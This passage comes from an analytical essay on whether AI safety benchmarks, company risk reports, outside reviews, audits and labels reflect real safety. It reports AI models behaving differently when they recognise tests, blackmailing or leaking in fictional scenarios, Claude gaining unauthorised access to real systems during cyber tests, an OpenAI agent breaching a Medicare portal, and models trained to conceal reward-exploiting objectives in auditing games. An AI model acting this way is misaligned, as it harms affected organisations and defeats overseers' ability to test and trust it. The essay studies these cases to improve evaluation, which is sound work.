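In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so p is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that the program outscored five of 21 real models. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they could all tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

F1 leaves out important information, as two of the real models illustrate. In the table, the share of unsafe records caught and the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B are calculated from the other published figures.

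| | Unsafe records caught | Safe records cleared | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 100% | 4% | About 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | About 55% | 97% | 0.702 | 0.76 |

Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini have practically the same F1 score, but Llama labelled almost everything unsafe, while o3-mini distinguished strongly between safe and unsafe records, with a d-prime of about 2.0. A company that used Llama to screen its agents' work would halt nearly all of it, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. With o3-mini, the company would get few false alarms but miss nearly half of the unsafe records. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates in the table, at least separates the two models and gives no credit for labelling every record the same way.

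This flaw in F1 gets worse as unsafe examples become more common. If 90 per cent of the records were unsafe, a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.947. Statisticians already knew about this flaw, and benchmark designers can avoid it by reporting results for safe and unsafe cases separately.

### Eighteen models in three different orders

Eighteen of the models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and their rankings differed greatly across the three benchmarks. For R-Judge, the table uses the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe.

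| Model | Rank on R-Judge | Rank on InjecAgent | Rank on AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Nova Lite | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranked as the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but on InjecAgent it followed malicious instructions in about two-thirds of the cases where it gave a valid response. Its AgentHarm result is also hard to interpret, because an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the least knowledgeable models in the group and may have tried some of the tasks and failed. But lack of knowledge does not guarantee a good score, since Mistral Nemo was equally weak on knowledge and came fifteenth.

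Wang and colleagues think the benchmarks can disagree and still be valid because they measure different behaviours, just as a driving test and an eye test can rank people differently. It is a mistake to report the result of any one benchmark as an agent's "safety".

The same audit shows how easily a comparison of a few models can mislead. Across 18 models, the correlation between how well they refused harmful tasks and how well they recognised safe records was +0.02. Among the first seven, it was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between caution and judgement. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

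Ren and colleagues' study had more models, but its borderline results are uncertain too. If their 26 models were a random sample, a measured correlation of 40 per cent would be compatible with a true correlation of anywhere from about 0 to 70 per cent. The uncertainty is probably greater still, because models from the same developer resemble one another.

The audit also contains evidence that safety benchmarks, taken as a whole, measure more than capability. AgentHarm scores agreed fairly well with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with forbidden requests, as expected for two tests of similar behaviour. The correlation was +0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' knowledge, though this estimate is imprecise, with a range of 0.17 to 0.97. Models with similar knowledge also behaved very differently. In fictional scenarios that gave models an opportunity to blackmail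 someone or leak information, Mistral Large did so in 85 per cent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 per cent. However, each of these models took each test only once.

### From a score to harm in the world

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Safety benchmarks are usually meant to measure some harm to people, but several steps separate that harm from the score. The designers choose a kind of harm, write prompts to represent it, label the model's replies, and reduce the labels to a number. Each step can lose information about the harm, so halving a model's toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm its users suffer.

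Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* In 68 per cent of them, the model receives a single message and gives a single reply. Such a test cannot show how a chatbot behaves when a teenager mentions self-harm only after an hour of conversation, or when someone extracts dangerous instructions one harmless-looking question at a time. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81 per cent cover only risks that the designers already knew about and wrote prompts for. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

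One advantage of simple tests is that a researcher can cheaply run the same thousand prompts on this year's model and last year's, which is harder with long conversations. Most of the benchmarks (89 per cent) use such fixed data. A fall in failures is evidence of improvement on those prompts, provided that the developer has not trained the model on them.

Most benchmarks also do not measure how serious a failure is. Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only measure in 79 per cent of them, so a crude insult may count as much as instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

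Pass rates also leave out how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the frequency of the relevant requests in real conversations:

Estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × frequency of such requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, which refused 97.8 per cent of benchmark prompts about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those about sexual content. In a collection of real chats, about 0.05 per cent of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93 per cent concerned sexual content. The formula gives about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, but its inputs give 900.) The failure rate for sexual content is about seven times that for self-harm, but the rate of unrefused requests is about 800 times as high.

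This calculation still doesn't measure harm. One bad reply to a suicidal user could matter more than all 900 of the others, and people may word real requests differently from benchmark prompts. But it shows why a higher average refusal rate could leave the people most at risk no better off, because a developer could raise the average by refusing more of the requests that users rarely make.

### One refusal score for several behaviours

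If "safety" is too broad for one score, a narrower property might work better. Refusing harmful requests is a good candidate because developers train models to do it. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues looked for this single property in HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University.

Four of its datasets seemed to measure refusal. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent, and almost every model passed almost every item. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between models. Saturation is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used AI benchmarks.

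Saturation may reflect an improvement in safety if developers have taught their models to refuse these requests, but it may also mean that the training data included the published prompts. Either way, a saturated benchmark cannot show whether next year's models are safer than this year's.

The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67 per cent. Stewart and colleagues examined how 81 models did on 398 of its items, using methods that psychologists developed for exams. If refusal is a single trait, one number for each model and a few for each item (such as its difficulty) should predict which models pass which items. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best version with one trait typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72 per cent, while a version with three traits gave it about 77 per cent and did better in all five rounds of the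 test.

The three traits matched the three kinds of item in HarmBench: direct requests for something harmful, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items were the most distinct. Stewart and colleagues think this is because a model's result on them depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. When the researchers left out the copyright items, the other two kinds remained partly separate, but the difference was small.

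In this analysis, HarmBench has 100 copyright items and 298 others. A hypothetical model that passes 268 of the others and no copyright items scores 67 per cent. A second hypothetical model that passes all 100 copyright items but only 168 of the others gets the same score, although it complies with 130 of the non-copyright requests and the first complies with 30. A developer that replaced the second model with the first would see no improvement in its score. If a developer reduced only its model's copying of song lyrics, the score would rise even though the model would be just as likely to help with a cyberattack.

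The combined score also complicated comparisons between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, results still differed by company on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues scored the three kinds separately, only one item still differed. They caution that separate scoring can also hide real differences between the companies. Two language models judged all the replies, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score, so HarmBench's original scoring method might produce different results.

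### How benchmark developers see their tests used

The people who build these tests also have doubts about them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks from universities and industry. The developers said that benchmarks should ideally measure progress, allow comparisons between companies and help hold them accountable. But they often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks for these purposes, or at all. One had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether other companies had adopted it.

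Another believed that companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and said that a good or bad score has no clear consequences except to let a company say its product is okay. A third worried that benchmarks could give AI developers a false sense of safety.

The interviewees who worked in industry based decisions about their own products on internal evaluations, not published benchmarks. The internal evaluations drew on users' conversations and feedback, and on staff who tried to make the system misbehave. These evaluations can change as soon as people start using a product in a new way. Only one of the five interviewees regularly updated his published benchmark. He thought a prompt was valid only until he shared it, because developers would soon collect it as training data.

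Five people recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts cannot represent the field. But their accounts suggest that the most useful evidence about safety may be inside companies, where outsiders cannot examine it, and that this evidence has more influence than public benchmark scores on what the companies do.

### Models that recognise tests

Benchmarks also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often recognise tests, and Pogorelec (2026) reported the same of a new Anthropic model in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post that describes its results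 as tentative, peralice (2026) found that another Anthropic model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at one task, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

Safety evaluations can also make systems look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. OpenAI is starting to track this gap directly, but outside researchers would need records of real use to do the same.

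## Do assurances from companies and regulators reflect safer systems?

Most people cannot examine an AI company's models, so they rely on assurances such as published risk reports or certification labels. Under the causal test, an assurance gives people warranted trust only if the company or regulator would have withheld or changed it had the system been worse.

| Assurance | What people see | What would have to be true for it to track safety |
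|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A company's rules for when it will add safeguards or stop | The company can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and follows its rules even when that is expensive |
| Risk report | The company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe | The evidence would have looked different if the models were dangerous |
| Outside review | Another organisation's opinion of that case | Reviewers see the important evidence and can publish criticism without losing by it |
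| Audit | The result of a check against a list of requirements | The list covers the properties that matter, and auditors test the system as well as the paperwork |
| Certificate or label | A mark on the product | Unsafe products fail to get one |
| Transparency score | A rating of how much a company discloses | Companies that disclose more also run safer systems |

A safety framework is a promise about what a company will do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about the third version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin objects that it dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that rules written years ahead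 would fit the actual dangers badly. But outsiders learn less from a flexible policy, because they can't predict what the company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

Thresholds also help only if people can agree on when a model has crossed them. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that automate research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

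### Anthropic's case for low misalignment risk

In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, which covers its models up to 15 July, Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In February it had called the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have little reason to raise its own estimate, so the change is some evidence that Anthropic bases its rating on facts.

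Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims. It argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly, and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little damage. It thought undiscovered misalignment that was severe and affected a model's behaviour in all situations was very unlikely, and it expected little harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in particular situations. If some of this was wrong, Anthropic thought monitoring and other safeguards might still prevent a catastrophe. It also argued that it had considered enough of the possible routes to disaster, and that the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment was low.

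Anthropic offered four lines of evidence against pervasive undiscovered misalignment: its experience with earlier models, exercises with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. It said that two of the four made such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

Moderately strong pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent chance of misalignment, and each line of evidence cuts the odds to a third of what they were. Four independent lines reduce the chance to about 1 per cent. If all four share a flaw that makes them worth no more than a single line, the chance falls only to 25 per cent.

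Recent models' ability to recognise tests could be such a flaw, because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested, and its predecessors might have done the same. In March, test recognition was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

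METR published its review of the August claims in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

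An example with invented figures shows why limited capability can support the conclusion on its own. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model tries to cause one, is able to, and gets past monitoring that stops half of all attempts. Suppose also that the evidence about alignment is so poor that the chance of the model trying could be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent.

| Chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe | Lowest estimate of risk | Highest estimate of risk |
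|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005% | 0.025% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.1% | 5% |

The weaker model poses little risk whatever its aims are, so a company can call the risk low without knowing them. If the stronger model's aims are also unknown, its risk could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, and the company would need better evidence about alignment or better monitoring before calling it low.

A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's summer 2025 models at very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed. Its conclusion also rested partly on what those models could not do, an argument that weakens with each new generation of models.

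### A right answer from weak evidence

In May 2026, METR distinguished even more sharply between a conclusion and the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued, partly from an internal survey about use of the model, that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could affect the answers. METR had also found in earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

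On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had suggested that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response. Such a revision makes the report more accurate without changing the model.

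Weak evidence matters even when the answer was right, because the same method will produce the next answer. Suppose a company's assessment gives a "low risk" result 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 80 per cent of the time when it is high. A more sensitive assessment also gives that result 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but only 10 per cent of the time when it is high. The table shows the chance that the risk is low after a "low risk" result from each assessment.

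| | Before the assessment | After "low" from the insensitive one | After "low" from the sensitive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| More capable models | 50% | 54% | 90% |

For today's models, a "low" rating from either assessment is usually right, and someone judging them by their record might not notice a difference. But the insensitive assessment adds almost nothing to what an informed reader already believed. If the company keeps using it on more capable models, it will keep producing reassuring verdicts, and nearly half of them could be wrong.

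### What outside reviewers can see and publish

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it altogether. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have learned that it existed.

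Anthropic has since offered better terms. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement announced on 15 October that gives six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can remove confidential information from it.

The first results under high access came out three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers, which is a legitimate concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation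 of that evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

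METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public counts against the suggestion that it merely shields companies from criticism. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor can impose conditions on a bank that ignores a warning, but METR can only publish its warnings. Publication puts pressure on a company if customers, investors or legislators read beyond the overall conclusion, which in October was that the risk was low.

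Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the review is written. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

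### When companies publish their own failures

Anthropic had reasons to keep quiet about the fourth incident, so its disclosure is credible for the same reason as OpenAI's admission about the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since made many more such admissions. Last Week in AI (2026) reported in September that the company had disclosed nine misalignment incidents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

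It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than those of a company that has published nothing. The number of cases that people see depends on three things:

Published incidents = incidents × share detected × share published

Suppose one company has 20 incidents, detects 95 per cent of them and publishes all it detects, while another has 100, detects 20 and publishes a quarter of those. The first would report 19 incidents and the second 5. Customers who preferred the second company for its shorter list would be choosing the one with five times as many incidents, and would give the first a reason to search less thoroughly.

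Disclosure can also come too late to help the people affected. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so for about three months officials had no reason to look for damage or reconsider how far they trusted OpenAI. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A company can publish many incidents and still be slow to notify those affected, so anyone judging its openness needs to know how quickly it disclosed incidents as well as how many.

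A company's explanation of an incident can also be more reassuring than the facts justify. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents involving Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz notes that it later walked the letter back. There had been a misconfiguration, since testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was online. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain what Claude did with that access.

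Risk reports also contain admissions. Anthropic's August report disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company did not run the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons on about 133 million chats with contractors. Most coverage passed over this, but The Next Web drew attention to it. Amodei counts the company's strong biological safeguards among its costly contributions to safety. He could be right about the public products, but anyone who assumed that the safeguards covered every use of the models was wrong for eleven months. The report also discloses that a production training run trained directly on misaligned behaviour and that agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz singles out both, among other items, in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

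### Labels and audits

Few members of the public will read a risk report, and a label is much easier to take in. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The label significantly raised people's trust and their willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes cases, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. Interviewees said a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but would do less to ease those about how well the system performed.

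The experiment shows that a label can raise trust. It could not test whether labels help people tell good systems from bad ones, because participants judged scenarios rather than actual systems. Whether a label should raise trust depends on how many unsafe products the certifier rejects, which people cannot tell from the logo alone.

Experience with websites suggests that a lax certification can be worse than none. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that did not. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little to verify what its customers told it, so dubious sites could get the seal easily, and they had the most to gain from looking respectable.

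Audits can be accurate if auditors have reason to be honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment to change this. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

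This is unusually direct evidence that better assurance can improve real-world results, but it is hard to apply to AI. An inspector can put a probe in a chimney and get a number that another inspector can reproduce. AI auditors can do something similar for narrow properties, such as a loan program's error rate for each group of applicants, but they have no comparable instrument for misalignment.

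### Acceptable risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on companies checking their own systems. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, has to reduce the risks until it judges the remaining risk "to be acceptable". For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the company assesses its own compliance and then attaches the CE mark, the same mark that appears on toys and kettles. Outside bodies check some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. If a company follows the official European technical standards, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements those standards cover.

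In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the Act treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "having acceptable risks". They consider this a simplistic idea of trust and accuse the EU of overselling what its regulation can achieve. From their review of research on trust in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU may fail to engineer citizens' trust, and that any trust it does gain may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

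A benefits office could consider the risk from its fraud detector acceptable and still not deserve a claimant's trust. Officials might accept a detector that wrongly flags 1 claimant in 500 because it saves far more money than correcting the mistakes costs. A claimant deciding whether to trust the office would want to know other things, such as whether it flags people like her more often and how long she would go without money while it corrected an error.

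Setting a limit on risk is a reasonable way for the EU to decide which products may be sold, since a law has to set a limit somewhere and no regulator can certify goodwill. But it is a problem when officials present the CE mark as a reason for trust, because a self-assessed system may carry the same mark as one that an outside body has tested. Nobody can yet compare the two kinds of system in practice, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

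### Scores for companies

Several groups now publish comparisons of AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the 2025 edition added questions and companies, so the fall doesn't mean every developer became more secretive.

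The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score does not show that its models are the safest. A developer could score well by publishing thorough documents about a dangerous model. Disclosure still helps outsiders discover such a danger, but companies were especially secretive about what outsiders would most need to know, including how people use the models and what effects the models have.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks experts to grade companies on safety itself. In its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. These grades address the public's concern more directly, but they depend more on the experts' opinions. The experts also work mostly from public documents and the companies' own answers,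 so a company may earn a better grade for good policies before anyone knows whether it follows them.

### Safety-washing

Companies can deliberately exploit all of these gaps. In *Beware safety-washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lizka Vaintrob adapted the term from "greenwashing", in which a firm exaggerates how much it does for the environment. An AI company safety-washes when it misleads people into thinking its products are safe or that safety is its priority. She worried that this would give the public a false sense of security and lead people who want to reduce the dangers of AI to support or work for companies that increase them.

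One reply is that nobody yet knows what adequate safety work is. An inspector can catch a greenwashing company by measuring its factory's emissions, but there is no agreed amount of safety research that would distinguish a sincere AI company from a cynical one. Cotra (2026) gives this reply some support in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, where she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Even good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to game them. She finds most company claims about such risks too imprecise to verify or disprove.

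If nobody knows what precautions would be adequate, a company's poor safety programme may be an honest attempt at an unsolved problem, which is a good reason to hesitate before accusing the company of bad faith. But the company doesn't know what would be adequate either, so it cannot honestly tell the public that its precautions are enough.

Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish far more of their evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators. She points to METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can now interpret the findings about as well as she can. Companies will not always allow this much disclosure. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example,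 contains redactions.

In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill warned that audits can displace the work they are supposed to protect. This is a case of Goodhart's law, in which professionals work toward whichever indicators are easiest to measure. She reported complaints from doctors that record-keeping took time they needed for listening to patients. An AI company's safety staff could likewise spend a month describing their monitoring to reviewers instead of repairing it. O'Neill wanted accountability that leaves professionals room to do their work and has people with enough time and expertise judge it. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident through something close to this, when people who intended to read the raw transcripts asked for them.

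## How can researchers tell work that improves systems from work that reassures?

When an AI company's staff spend a month describing their monitoring to reviewers, they may produce only a reassuring document, or they may find a fault and fix it. Someone who reads the report can't easily tell which happened. Researchers can look at what the work changed, and then apply tests that purely reassuring work would probably fail.

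### Three kinds of work

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI program to warn its staff about dangerous drug combinations. An engineer who adds 200 combinations that the program used to miss has changed the system. A researcher who runs it on old prescriptions and finds that it misses one dangerous combination in 12 has improved what people know about the system without changing it. A designer who puts a "Checked by AI" sticker on every bag has done neither, though customers may feel safer.

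The researcher's work will probably lower trust in the program. Pharmacists who hear about the missed combinations will check more prescriptions themselves, and patients will be safer even though nobody has changed the program. If the chain judged its staff by how much people trusted the program, it would count the researcher's month as a failure and the designer's as a success.

One project can do more than one of these things. The researcher's list of missed combinations is what the engineer needs, and a sticker showing the miss rate would convey some knowledge. Classifying a project's effects is therefore better than classifying the project as a whole. Motives are a poor guide to those effects, since a company that measures its error rate for an advertisement still learns what the rate is.

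Five tests help to separate these effects, but each can wrongly reject useful work or pass work that only reassures people.

### Change the system and see whether the verdict changes

Trust in a system is warranted only if it would change when the system's trustworthiness changed. Researchers can test evidence about a system in the same way. If they deliberately damage the system and the evidence looks as good as before, the evidence reflected little of what the system had learned.

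*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested a popular kind of explanation. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. The researchers replaced what trained image classifiers had learned with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned was left. The classifiers then held no learned information about birds, for example, so a map explaining why one labeled an image "bird" should have changed. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM showed no change, while those from GradCAM and simple gradients (which measure how much the answer would shift if a pixel changed slightly) did change.

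In a second check, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new models until these matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A model can do this only by memorising, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop's maps for these models looked different from its maps for the original models but still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

The maps were convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model at all. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for answering "bird". Some methods also multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. In the simplest kind of model, this gives:

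Importance of a pixel = weight × brightness

The map multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, so a black pixel, with a brightness of 0, always has an importance of 0. A map of a white digit on a black background therefore keeps the digit's shape even when the weights are random. In one case, Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network and could still make out a bird in the map, which would have reassured anyone judging by eye. But the correlation between the original map and the new one had fallen to about zero once they took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.

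Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each ideally standing for one concept. To score a feature, researchers have a language model describe it and check how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar, especially for larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control where a trained model received random noise in place of each word.

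This is stronger evidence against the scores than against autoencoders. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one word or a few, while in the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The autoencoders may have found something real in those later layers, but a high average score can't show that.

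Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and made part of the autoencoder random instead.

| What the score measures | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a description when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
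| Making precise edits to what the model says | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions still learned something. In one, each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, and the rest of the autoencoder trained freely. The table therefore shows that an autoencoder can reach these scores with little learning of the features themselves, but not that full training achieves nothing.

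Other methods have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several kinds of analysis can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods produced signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

The check can wrongly fail a method, because its result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed, because its maps looked different from those of a random model. The check can also pass a misleading method. For example, a method that highlighted the least important pixels would pass because it would give a different map for every model.

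### Plant a known fault and see whether the method finds it

When researchers plant a fault in a system themselves, they can check whether an investigation finds it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Investigators who did not know the objective then tried to discover it in an "auditing game". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

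Such games are hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which starts afresh each time. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to it. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and ended every attempt with ten guesses at the behaviour.

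| What the investigator could use | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

When models were steered towards honesty to uncover their secrets, they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted its time on false leads. A developer could have demonstrated the steering on a single model, obtained a dramatic confession and reassured people.

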